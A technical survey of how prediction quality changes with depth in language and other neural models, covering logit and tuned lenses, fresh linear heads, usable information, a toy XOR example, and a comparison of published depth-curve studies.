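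The labels for the shares are questionable even for Sona. The four iterations of a block share their weights and seem to differ only in a learned vector that marks the iteration number. The share near zero may therefore mean only that these markers matter little. Applying a block eight times takes more computation than applying it once, so it seems wrong to exclude the 47.9% from the effect of depth. Some of that share could come from the original head receiving hidden states closer to those it was trained on. Training a fresh head for each of the first two rows of the table would show how much.

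A fresh head removes the calibration problem. Dividing the original scores by T is the same as using the head W/T, which training could find. A fully trained fresh head therefore has a training loss at least as low as the recalibrated original, and it can correct shifts and changes of coordinates that a temperature can't. Retraining the head does not show how much of the improvement comes from having more blocks and how much from what those blocks learned. In an ordinary decoder, random blocks are the closest substitute for repeated blocks, because they keep the number of blocks the same while removing everything the blocks learned.

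## What a curve of quality against depth means

If the heads have converged and a clear improvement between two depths remains after the controls, the blocks in between have brought information to the position that the head reads, put it into a form that a linear head can use, or both. They cannot have added information about the next token to the decoder as a whole.

### The whole text is there from the start

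Write H_k for the hidden states at all positions after k blocks, and Y for the next token. Block k + 1 computes H_(k+1) from H_k alone, without randomness and without a second look at the text. The data processing inequality therefore gives

I(Y; H_(k+1)) ≤ I(Y; H_k).

Here I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about Y for a predictor with unlimited computing power. The embeddings at depth 0 already contain the whole text, so this information is at its maximum before the first block runs.

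At the one position that the head reads, though, the total can rise as attention brings in earlier tokens. In principle, one block is enough to complete this rise. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard decoder almost surely has different hidden states at the last position for any two different prompts, at random initialization and after any number of training steps. The first k blocks are themselves a smaller decoder, so the argument should hold at every depth from 1 upward. Mutual information at the last position would then rise only between depths 0 and 1.

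The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. They also recovered prompts exactly from the hidden states at a single layer. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying vocabulary items at each position until the model produces the observed state. It needs the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that only one input matches the hidden states, and that the difficulty is in computing it.

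Coarser measurements do show a gradual rise with depth. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states over 262,144 texts. At a given token position, deeper layers had higher entropy, and their entropy kept growing over longer stretches of preceding text before leveling off. If exact states already differ from text to text after one block, the growth with depth must come from differences becoming large enough to affect the estimate. So attention may well deliver context gradually in practice, but by making existing differences larger rather than by adding new information.

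### Usable information

This argument is awkward for anyone who trains probes, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* pointed out in 2020. If every sentence has its own set of hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The paper also shows that, for a property T and a hidden state R, any probe q gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

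I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H(T) is the entropy of T and H_q is the probe's cross-entropy. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. But a perfect probe would reveal only facts about language and nothing about the model. By the same reasoning, a perfect nonlinear head would turn the depth curve into a flat line from depth 1 onward.

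The paper's own experiments show that real probes measure something other than mutual information. The experiments compared how much BERT's hidden states and simple word embeddings reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages. Mutual information can't be lower for BERT than for the embeddings, since BERT's states also identify the word. But the estimates were lower for BERT in six languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data. It calls for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", and a footnote mentions one possible attempt.

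That attempt is by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin by choosing a predictive family 𝒱, the set of predictors that the observer can use. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any member f of the family can approach:

H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[X](Y)].

Usable information is the improvement over having no input, written ∅:

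I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 is smaller, computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text, so decryption adds no mutual information, but it makes the message far more useful to an ordinary reader. They describe this as creating usable information, while *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it as making existing information more usable.

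For a depth curve, 𝒱 is the set of all fresh heads. The loss L(k) is an estimate of H_𝒱(Y | h_k), usually an overestimate because training may not find the best head. H_𝒱(Y | ∅) is the loss from predicting every token at its overall frequency, which is the same at every depth. So if both heads are close to optimal, a 0.3-nat drop in loss between two depths means that usable information rose by 0.3 nats.

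As a technical condition, the family must let a predictor ignore its input and still return any prediction it could otherwise make. A linear head with bias terms can do this by setting its other weights to zero. Without biases, and with a normalization that only rescales, the only constant prediction it can make is equal probability for every token. The head therefore needs a bias term if the results are to be reported as usable information.

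The objection and the definition are compatible because they concern different families of heads. Even the logit lens can produce a curve of usable information, as in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025). But its family contains only one fixed head, so there is nothing to minimize over, and the curve can fall far below the information a trained linear head could use.

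### Two blocks that compute XOR

A small example shows how usable information can mislead about which block matters. Take a text of two random bits followed by their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Code each bit as s = 1 or s = −1. The hidden state at the second position has three coordinates, and the model works as follows:

- At depth 0, the state is (s₂, 0, 0).
- Block 1 uses attention to copy the first bit across, giving (s₂, s₁, 0).
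- Block 2 uses its feed-forward sublayer to compute t = 1 − ReLU(s₁ + s₂) − ReLU(−s₁ − s₂), giving (s₂, s₁, t).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so t is 1 when the bits differ and −1 when they match. All the states at a given depth have the same length, so normalization changes nothing important.

| Depth | Mutual information, both positions | Mutual information, second position | Lowest cross-entropy of a linear head | Best accuracy of a linear head |
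|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 75% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |

At depth 1 the second position has everything needed to compute the answer, but a linear head still can't get its loss below 1 bit. With all the weights at zero, both answers get a probability of one half. The gradient is zero there because the XOR is independent of each bit taken separately, and the problem is convex, so this is the global minimum.

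Removing either block raises the loss back to 1 bit, so the prediction depends on both. The cross-entropy curve would lead a reader to credit block 2 alone, because it is flat from depth 0 to depth 1 and then drops by the full bit. But without block 1, block 2 receives (s₂, 0, 0) and computes t = 0 for every input. Retraining the head can't help because the first bit never reaches it.

Changing the readout or the quality measure changes how much of the improvement is attributed to each block, even when the model stays the same. A head with a hidden layer could compute XOR at depth 1, so its curve would show the whole improvement at block 1. If quality is measured by accuracy, the improvement is split evenly between the blocks, because a linear head chosen for accuracy can get three of the four cases right at depth 1.

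Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, provides a trained counterpart to the invented example, a two-layer transformer that predicts the XOR of a cell and its two neighbors in a row of bits. Unlike a decoder, it attends in both directions. Linear probes for the XOR scored 51.6% on the embeddings, 56.8% after the first layer and 98.4% after the second. But disabling the first layer cut accuracy from 100% to 20.5% in one model and 13.1% in another. The layers divided the work less cleanly than in the invented example, since probes after the first layer recovered each neighbor's value only about 75% of the time. Gray also proves that a single block could compute the XOR, so the model learned to split the work between layers even though the task doesn't require it.

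An XOR may not be so completely hidden in a large model. In the LessWrong discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one researcher reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read XORs that seemed useless to the model. Another tried something similar on a different model and reached at most 75% accuracy, which a probe can achieve by computing OR. A third suggests that the XORs are a by-product of the model computing one feature slightly differently when another is present, a difference that a probe can detect. If so, part of a rise in usable information may be a side effect of other computations.

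### Steep rises, plateaus, late jumps and dips

A steep rise in quality over a few blocks can mean that those blocks compute something new, as block 2 does in the XOR example. They may also be fetching information from earlier tokens, or converting an answer that earlier blocks had already encoded nonlinearly into a form the linear head can read. A head with a hidden layer helps identify this last case, because its curve would rise earlier than the linear head's. Letting the head read the last few positions side by side tests for fetching. If much of the rise disappears, the blocks were mostly moving information available nearby.

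Blocks on a plateau may be doing little, or they may be preparing information for later blocks, as block 1 does in the XOR example, or for later positions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looked for answers that linear readouts miss, across 12 tasks and six models. In one case, the logit lens and a simplified tuned lens had the right answer among their top ten only 8.1% of the time, while a small neural network reached 91.2% (34.6% on a control task). Such cases were unusual. The logit lens was enough in 61 of the 72 combinations of model and task, and only the neural network worked in five. The simplified tuned lens could only rescale and shift individual coordinates, so a retrained head might have found some of what it missed.

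In five other combinations, no readout recovered the answer, yet adding a suitable vector to the hidden state made the model produce it 46% to 90% of the time. So even a plateau under several kinds of readout doesn't prove that the blocks are idle.

With the logit lens, a jump over the last block or two often reflects a change of format. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the first and last layers turned hidden states by almost 90 degrees, while the middle layers turned them much less. But a large angle doesn't show that only the format changed, since a block that computes something new can also turn the state. A fresh head largely avoids the format problem because it can undo an invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation. If the jump remains with fresh heads at every depth, including N, the last blocks may be finishing a real computation,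 or correcting the model's confidence in a way that a linear head couldn't.

Adding a block can make quality worse, which appears as a dip in the curve, because the head receives only the sum h_k + F_k(h_k) and can't always separate the two parts. The block may overwrite useful information or compress it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found a dip in its probing results at 40% to 60% of the depth, which coincided with the layers where the hidden states were most compressed. Other work associates these layers with the model's strongest representations, so a dip doesn't necessarily mean that a block made the representation worse. Dips can also come from heads that are harder to train at some depths, or from a small test set.

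Some dips are close to inevitable. A linear step that uses only the current position's state can't help an optimal linear head, because the head could have included that step in its own weights. The step can only preserve usable information or lose some. This probably explains a small irregularity in Alain and Bengio's trained digit-recognition network, where probe error fell at every stage except the output of a linear layer before its activation function. In a decoder block, any true gain for a linear head must therefore come from a nonlinear step or from another position.

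To check whether a dip comes from overwriting, one can train a head on h_k and h_(k+1) together. Its best possible loss can't be higher than that of a head on either state alone, apart from small effects of how the two are normalized. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls the improvement over h_k alone usable conditional information. If the loss is lower than with h_k alone when the head has both states, but higher when it has only h_(k+1), the block added some useful information and obscured some that was already there.

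### One 12-block model, two lenses

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measured how often the correct next token ranked first at each depth of GPT-2 Small, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. Neither readout uses a newly trained output head. The last column gives the share of tokens that the tuned lens first predicts correctly at that depth.

| Depth k | Logit lens | Tuned lens | First right here |
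|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.9% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% |

With the logit lens, accuracy passes half of its total gain at depth 9, after the block that Balogh numbers 8 (counting from 0). With the tuned lens, it does so one block earlier. The choice of lens has a larger effect on the first and last blocks. With the logit lens, the last block adds 4.6 points and the first adds 2.3, so the last looks twice as important. With the tuned lens, the last block adds 1.7 points and the first adds 5.5, so the first looks about three times as important.

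With both lenses, accuracy rises slowly from depth 1 to depth 5 and fastest from about depth 7 to depth 10. That pattern is more reliable than the exact halfway point or the ranking of the first and last blocks. Newly trained heads could still change it, especially at early depths, where relying on the original head probably limits the translator most.

### Accuracy, nats, perplexity and agreement

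Accuracy depends only on which token comes first. If the correct token rises from 1,000th place to second, accuracy stays the same. Cross-entropy, measured in nats, changes whenever the correct token's probability changes, so it matches the definition of usable information. However, a few very unlikely tokens can have a large effect on it.

Plotting perplexity instead of loss can make much more of the improvement appear in the early blocks. In the invented 24-block model from the discussion of controls, the loss falls from 5.20 to 3.10 nats. If we interpolate between the measured depths, half of the improvement in loss comes by about depth 7, but half of the improvement in perplexity comes by about depth 3. A claim such as "half the improvement happens in the first eighth of the model" is therefore meaningless without specifying loss or perplexity.

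Whether a component appears to help can depend on the measure. Balogh compared GPT-2 Small's predictions before and after its last feed-forward sublayer, and sorted the tokens by how many of seven selected neurons fired. All seven fired for 77,950 tokens. On those tokens, the sublayer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, a net gain of about 5 percentage points in accuracy, but the average probability of the correct token fell by 0.020. Over all 204,800 tokens, Balogh's figures imply an average fall of about 0.010. Judged by average probability, the sublayer does harm, and Balogh suggests skipping it for the 77,950 tokens. Cross-entropy might support a different decision, because the sublayer raised probabilities most where few of the neurons fired. The model was less confident there, and the same increase in probability reduces cross-entropy more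 when the starting probability is low.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, measures a truncated model's agreement with the full model by the KL divergence from the full model's probabilities and by how often the two share a top choice. With the original head at depth N, agreement is perfect by definition, so it improves over the last block even if that block makes the predictions worse. If the full model's probabilities are exactly right, the average KL divergence equals the extra cross-entropy, L(k) − L_orig(N). The less accurate those probabilities are, the more the KL and cross-entropy curves can differ.

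*LLM Microscope* (2025) also computes the correct token's rank at each layer, the entropy of the prediction, and whether the correct token is among the most probable tokens that together reach a set total probability. Rank usefully supplements accuracy because it shows when the correct token moves up, even if it doesn't reach first place. Entropy measures only how spread out the prediction is, so it also falls when the model becomes more confident in a wrong token.

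For most studies, cross-entropy in nats is the best main measure, with accuracy plotted beside it. Agreement with the full model is better when the aim is to replace that model with one that behaves the same way but uses less compute.

### What an average over tokens hides

The curve averages loss over tokens, so it can be smooth even if each token's prediction improves abruptly. Suppose every token's loss falls from 6 nats to 0 in a 12-block model. Each token's loss could fall by 0.5 nats at every block, or it could fall all at once, at a different block for each twelfth of the tokens. The average curve is the same straight line in both cases.

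In Balogh's examples, the correct token takes the lead at very different depths. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" ranks first after the first block, and the last feed-forward sublayer slightly lowers the model's confidence in it. In a sentence about the 1969 landing, "moon" overtakes "planet" only in the eleventh block. In a sentence giving the speed of light in kilometers per second, the word "second" ranks first only after the twelfth block.

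The average also doesn't show how many predictions go from right to wrong. With the tuned lens, 47.0% of tokens are predicted correctly at some depth but only 39.0% at the end, so about 8% are right partway up and wrong in the final prediction. In the last block, 3.0% of tokens are predicted correctly for the first time, but accuracy rises by only 1.7 points, so at least 1.3% must have gone from right to wrong there. Some of the early correct predictions are probably lucky guesses of common words, so the later blocks did not necessarily destroy real knowledge.

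Usable information has a version for single tokens, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls pointwise 𝒱-information. At depth k it is

log q_k(y) − log q_∅(y),

where q_k(y) is the probability that the head gives the correct token and q_∅(y) is that token's overall frequency. Its average over all tokens is the usable information at that depth, but for one token it can be negative. For example, if a token makes up 1 in 1,000 of the text and the head gives it a probability of 1 in 2,000, the value is −1 bit, so ignoring the context would have worked better.

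Plotting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of these values at each depth shows whether an average gain is widespread or comes from a few tokens. Seeing whether individual predictions change suddenly requires following the same tokens across depths. Aligning tokens at the depth of their largest improvement and then averaging produces a sharp step even when the changes are random, so it is safer to group tokens by a property fixed in advance, such as their frequency or the full model's loss on them.

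## What published depth curves show

Few published depth curves come from the exact method of training a new full-size head at every depth. Tseng and De Sa trained one after every layer of two models, and Pan and colleagues trained theirs at eight depths. Most other researchers use the original head, with or without a translator in front of it. *LLM Microscope*, for example, applies the original head after every layer and computes the cross-entropy of the true next token. One well-known study fits a new linear function at every layer, but to an unusual target. These methods differ so much that two curves can disagree even if the models work the same way.

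### Frequent words first, specific words later

*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) gives a common description, based on the logit lens and GPT-2, in which the correct next token appears roughly in the middle layers and later layers raise its probability. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* measured which tokens models predict in the layers before the correct one appears. The researchers cut off passages of English Wikipedia at random points and gave them to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They read the predictions at each layer with the tuned lens and grouped the top-ranked tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia.

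The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten was the top prediction more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% in the final output. Tokens outside the most common thousand made up only about 10% of the top predictions after the first layer, and their share roughly quadrupled by the last layer. Later layers changed almost 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most common tokens, and nearly all of those outside the most common thousand.

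A readout that ignores the context also favors frequent words, so the researchers checked whether the tuned lens was producing this pattern by itself. They first compared average probabilities and found that the lens gave common tokens about as much probability as the final layer did. This doesn't rule out the lens as the cause, because a lens that ignores the hidden state and always outputs the overall token frequencies would also pass the test. If "the" is the most frequent token and makes up 5% of the text, such a lens gives "the" the correct average probability but makes it the top prediction every time.

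In their other, more convincing check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. A lens that had only learned word frequencies would then have treated "the" as rare, but "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. The preference for frequent words therefore doesn't come only from training the lens, although the test covers just one word in one model.

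How early a prediction appears also depends on the kind of word. When Pythia-6.9B or Llama3-8B ended up predicting a determiner such as "the", that word first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32, on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20. First arrivals exaggerate this difference, because a lens that outputs "the" at most early positions will be right by accident whenever the model later chooses "the". But the pattern was similar for the last time each word reached the top rank.

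Difficulty has a similar effect within multi-token answers. In a three-token answer such as "New York City", the last token is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled three-token facts, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the model chose between them later. The researchers tested this by copying a hidden state from a sentiment question into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter if they copied the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" if they copied it at a later one. The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change well in three models but not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" also ranked high even though it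 was not an option.

Such patterns appear only when the context makes sense. *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion* computed statistics of each layer's output distribution in GPT-2 and Pythia. These statistics rose over the layers and then leveled off on ordinary prompts, but stayed flat on prompts with shuffled tokens.

### A new linear fit at every layer

He and Su (2024) make the strongest claim about depth curves in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They report that every layer contributes equally to predicting the next token, in models with 117 million (GPT-1) to 14 billion parameters. The models include Llama, Mistral and phi, as well as RWKV and Mamba, which are not transformers.

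At each layer, He and Su fit a new linear regression to the hidden states. But the regression does not give a score to each vocabulary item. It predicts a single number x, the position of the next token in the vocabulary list, and they measure the share of variance that it leaves unexplained:

PR = Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x̂ is the predicted number and x̄ is the average. Their law states that this residual shrinks by the same factor ρ at every layer:

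PR_k ≈ ρ^(k−1) × PR_1.

This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The correlation between log PR and layer number was about −0.98 or stronger in every model shown. The paper concludes from this that the model reaches half of its predictive ability exactly at the middle layer.

This is a fair description of their measure, but it is a poor proxy for next-token prediction. Mistaking token 40,000 for token 100 produces about 160,000 times as much squared error as mistaking token 200 for token 100, whatever the words are. If the next token is equally likely to be number 100 or number 40,000, the best prediction is 20,050, which may belong to an unrelated word. Common tokenizers number their tokens roughly from frequent to rare, so the regression is probably largely predicting how rare the next token will be.

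He and Su tested this dependence by shuffling the vocabulary. The residual still tended to fall with depth, but the law was no longer clear. Shuffling would not affect a fresh head, since renumbering the tokens only reorders its rows. The law therefore can't describe how much a linear head can learn about the next token.

The choice of text also favored the result. He and Su used whichever of their eight datasets gave the strongest correlation for each model, unless they state otherwise. When they tried the RedPajama dataset on four models, the law was unclear, though the residual still tended to fall. The law was also unclear when they used a different measure, which compares how tightly the hidden states for each next token cluster.

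Even a correlation of −0.99 is weak evidence that the steps are equal. If the drop from one layer to the next in a 12-layer model shrank steadily until the last drop was a third of the first, the correlation between the model's curve and the layer number would still be −0.99. The law also leaves out depth 0, so it doesn't measure what the first block contributes. In Balogh's tuned-lens curve for GPT-2 Small, that block added 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, more than all but one of the others.

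The regression is fitted and scored on the same text, which overstates the fit when the text is short. For Llama 2 13B, the regression has 5,120 inputs and the text was 100 passages of at most 512 tokens, or about 51,000 positions, so even random inputs would explain about 10% of the variance. This overfitting lowers the residual by roughly the same proportion at every layer, so it should hardly change the slope on a logarithmic axis, but it complicates comparisons between models. He and Su found lower residuals in larger models, but larger models usually have wider hidden states, which give the regression more inputs.

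The general decline is real, however, and comes from training. In an untrained Pythia-1B, the residual could rise with depth. The steady fall appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. In larger models, each layer tended to reduce the residual by a smaller proportion (ρ was closer to 1), but the total reduction was greater.

### Dense, grown and looped models

Two models of the same depth can have very different histories. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three kinds:

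- A dense model trains all its layers from the start.
- A grown model starts with four layers. Training stops several times to duplicate four neighboring layers, and the copies then train separately.
- A looped model applies one group of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time.

The models come in three sizes, with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters in the dense version. At the largest size, text passes through 36 layers in all three kinds of model, but the looped model has only 28 distinct layers because it applies a group of eight twice.

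Kapl and colleagues read out predictions at every depth with both the logit lens and a tuned lens. They had the truncated model answer questions from 19 tasks at each depth, with ten worked examples in the prompt. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. They plotted the curves but did not list the values.

This measure can rise later than next-token accuracy, because an answer may need several correct tokens in a row. If each of three tokens is right with probability 0.5, the whole answer is right only 13% of the time, compared with 73% when the probability is 0.9. F1 gives credit for partly correct answers, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

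Kapl and colleagues caution that their readouts test how accessible a prediction is and do not by themselves identify the layers that compute it. In the looped model, for example, layers 19 to 26 are layers 11 to 18 run a second time. If the score rises more during the second pass, the difference comes from the input to that pass, since the weights are the same.

Growing a model also produces repeated patterns. Kapl and colleagues looked for induction heads, parts of the attention sublayer that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it. In the largest grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. They recurred at multiples of four layers, including in later layers. The dense model had no comparable pattern. Where a computation happens therefore depends partly on how the model was built, although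 the study trained only one language model of each kind at each size.

### Diffusion, protein and speech models

Masked diffusion models write text by filling in masked tokens over many passes, using context from both sides. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the 32-layer LLaDA-8B-Instruct on ten grade-school math problems. They applied the original output head after every layer and compared its predictions with the model's final text. Early layers predicted that text poorly, while late layers did much better in both accuracy and cross-entropy.

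The average curve combines two tasks. At positions the model has already filled in, the token is part of the input and the head mostly needs to recover it, while at masked positions the model has to predict it. Accuracy was higher at the filled positions, but it also improved with depth at the masked ones, so better copying doesn't fully explain the late improvement. Unlike in ordinary decoders, the correct answer during an early pass may be a token that the model fills in many passes later, so even the full model sometimes predicts a different one. The poor scores of the early layers may also come from the original head, as they often do in decoders.

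Protein models predict amino acids instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* compared 26 of them from seven families. It measured how closely each layer agrees with the final output, using a readout tuned separately for that layer, and how well each layer predicts the effects of mutations, using the model's original head. For the mutation test, it ranked mutated proteins by the model's scores and correlated this ranking with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments.

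The two measures show different amounts of change in the late layers. The KL divergence from the final output usually fell slowly at first and more clearly toward the end. But in ESM2 models with at least 650 million parameters, most of the improvement on the mutation test came around the middle layers, and the final layers added little. In the larger ProGen2 models, the mutation score hardly changed after about half of the layers. The KL divergence reaches zero at the last layer by definition, while the mutation test is scored against an outside standard. Late layers in these models seem to keep adjusting the probabilities without ranking mutations much better.

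ESM3, another protein model, does not follow this pattern. Its mutation score was nearly flat over the first 60% of the layers and then rose. ESM3 can take a protein's amino-acid sequence or its three-dimensional structure as input. For the same protein, the two inputs led to very similar hidden states over the first 60% of the layers and less similar ones afterward. The researchers suggest that the early layers mainly align the two kinds of input. But the original head might also be failing to read information present in those layers, and training new heads on them could test this with very little compute. A new head needs only about 31,000 weights, since there are about 20 amino acids to choose from and the hidden state in the open version of ESM3 has a width of 1,536.

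In speech recognition, a model's last layer is not always the best one, even for the kind of output the model was trained to produce. In *When Less Is More?*, De Cristofaro, Vietti and colleagues (2025) used the original output layer of a wav2vec2 model to transcribe the sounds of Sardinian, which they treat as new to the model. The model is an encoder, so it processes the whole recording before transcribing it.

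| Last layer kept | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|
| 19 | 66.07% |
| 20 | 50.03% |
| 21 | 38.92% |
| 22 | 35.40% |
| 23 | 36.50% |
| 24 (full model) | 36.73% |

Stopping two layers early lowered the error rate by 1.33 percentage points. De Cristofaro and colleagues suggest that the middle layers preserve the sounds more faithfully, and they found 53 phonemes that were right at layer 22 or 23 but wrong at layer 24. However, they also report that the number of correct phonemes fell steadily as they removed layers. The error rate counts substitutions, deletions and insertions:

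error rate = (S + D + I) / N = (N − correct + I) / N,

where N is the number of phonemes in the reference. If fewer phonemes were correct at layer 22, then its lower error rate must come entirely from fewer insertions, assuming that both counts use the same alignment. On this reading, the last two layers corrected more phonemes than they spoiled but also added more sounds that weren't there. The test set contains 48 short recordings by four speakers, about three and a quarter minutes in total, so the difference between layers 22 and 24 probably amounts to a few dozen phonemes.

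### Curves for something the model does not output

A curve for one target can peak in the middle while a curve for the model's own output keeps improving to the end. Suppose a middle layer of a model that describes pictures represents both that the animal is a lion and that the next word is probably "sleeping". The model is trained to predict the word. If nothing later in the text depends on the kind of animal, later blocks can overwrite that information without increasing the training loss. A new head for the image class would then do best in the middle, while a new head for the next word would do best at the end. These results are compatible because the two heads measure usable information about different targets. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, by contrast, image class was the network's own output, and the last layer predicted it best.

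He and Su used their regression to predict the previous, current and next two tokens from the same hidden states in GPT2-XL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RWKV-Raven-14B and Mamba-2.8B. With increasing depth, the fit worsened for the previous and current tokens but improved for the two future tokens. The arbitrary numbering of tokens affects all four targets, so it is unlikely to explain these opposite trends. *From Words to Amino Acids* also cites work by Skean and colleagues, in which middle layers could beat the last layer on many tasks that use hidden states as summaries of a text.

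A probe trained on a different target can still score highest in the final blocks. In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) tested how well the distance from the camera to the objects in a scene can be predicted from each layer of a vision-language model. They trained a new nonlinear probe on each of the 36 layers of Molmo2-ER, using distances estimated by another model as labels. The score is the share of pixels for which the predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the label. It began at about 0.71, fell to 0.66 near layer 8 and reached its maximum of about 0.76 in the final blocks.

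Further training to control a robot changed the end of this curve. MolmoAct2-LIBERO, which started from the same weights, scored lower than the original model at every layer. Over the last eight layers its score fell from about 0.63 to 0.51, while the original's rose from 0.71 to 0.75. The component that produces the robot's movements reads from every layer, so training may have done little to keep distances readable at the last one.

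Hackett and colleagues also found evidence that the late layers obscure the information. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs of the last three layers and trained a new probe, the robot model's final score rose from 0.506 to 0.584. The same deletion raised the original model's score by only 0.015.

Their results also show how much a probe can miss. In the original model, a probe on the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to each layer scored 0.80 to 0.84 through most of the layers. A probe on the full hidden state, which includes that sum, scored only 0.66 to 0.75. Hackett and colleagues suggest that the large initial embeddings obscure the distance information. If so, the dip near layer 8 does not mean that the hidden state lacked this information there.

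### The curves side by side

The table lists the main curves, including two from studies already discussed. Of the text studies listed, only the first two trained or fitted a replacement for the original head.

| Study | Models | Readout | Target and measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 7B to 70B | Fresh heads and larger exits at eight depths | True next token, cross-entropy | Lower loss at deeper exits |
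| He and Su | 117M to 14B | New linear regression | Number of the next token, unexplained variance | Falls by about 0.7% per layer in GPT-1 |
| Balogh | GPT-2 Small | Original head, tuned lens | True next token, accuracy | From 3.5% to 39.0% with the tuned lens |
| *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* | Four models, 1.5B to 8B | Tuned lens | Model's own final token, share of predictions that change | Almost 80% for common tokens after layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B |
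| Kapl and colleagues | Dense, grown and looped, 360M to 3B | Original head, tuned lens | Correct answer, F1 | Plotted without values |
| Zhong and colleagues | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Original head | Model's own final text, accuracy and cross-entropy | Late layers much better than early ones |
| *From Words to Amino Acids* | 26 protein models | Tuned readout | Model's own final output, KL divergence | Clearest fall usually in later layers |
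| *From Words to Amino Acids* | 26 protein models | Original head | Measured mutation effects, rank correlation | Levels off in most large models |
| De Cristofaro and colleagues | wav2vec2 | Original head | Phonemes, error rate | 35.40% at layer 22, 36.73% at layer 24 |
| Hackett and colleagues | Molmo2-ER | New nonlinear probe | Distances in a scene, share within a factor of 1.25 | 0.71 at first, 0.66 near layer 8, 0.76 near the end |

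### Do all layers help equally, or do late layers add little?

He and Su conclude that all layers contribute equally, while *From Words to Amino Acids* and the studies it builds on conclude that many late layers contribute little. The obvious suspect is the logarithmic axis, since equal proportional improvements become smaller and smaller in absolute terms. Suppose the residual falls by the same factor at every layer and ends at a fraction r of its starting value. The share of the total fall that has happened by the middle layer is

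(1 − √r) / (1 − r) = 1 / (1 + √r).

In GPT-1, ρ is about 0.993, so the residual falls by only 7.4% over the 11 steps from layer 1 to layer 12 (0.993¹¹ ≈ 0.926). By the formula, 51% of that fall happens by the middle layer, so the curve is practically straight on either kind of axis. For 90% of the fall to happen in the first half, the residual would have to end at about 1% of its starting value. A linear function of the hidden state is very unlikely to predict the next token's number that well in any model. The choice of axis therefore explains almost none of the disagreement.

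The target and the measure are a better explanation. In Balogh's tuned-lens curve for GPT-2 Small, the blocks after the first each add between 0.7 and 5.6 percentage points of accuracy. The law reported by He and Su covers several sizes of GPT-2, so whether these models show equal contributions depends on how one measures them. The correlation test wouldn't show this difference very clearly. From depth 1 onward, the logarithm of the error rate in Balogh's curve has a correlation of −0.96 with depth, even though some blocks add eight times as much accuracy as others.

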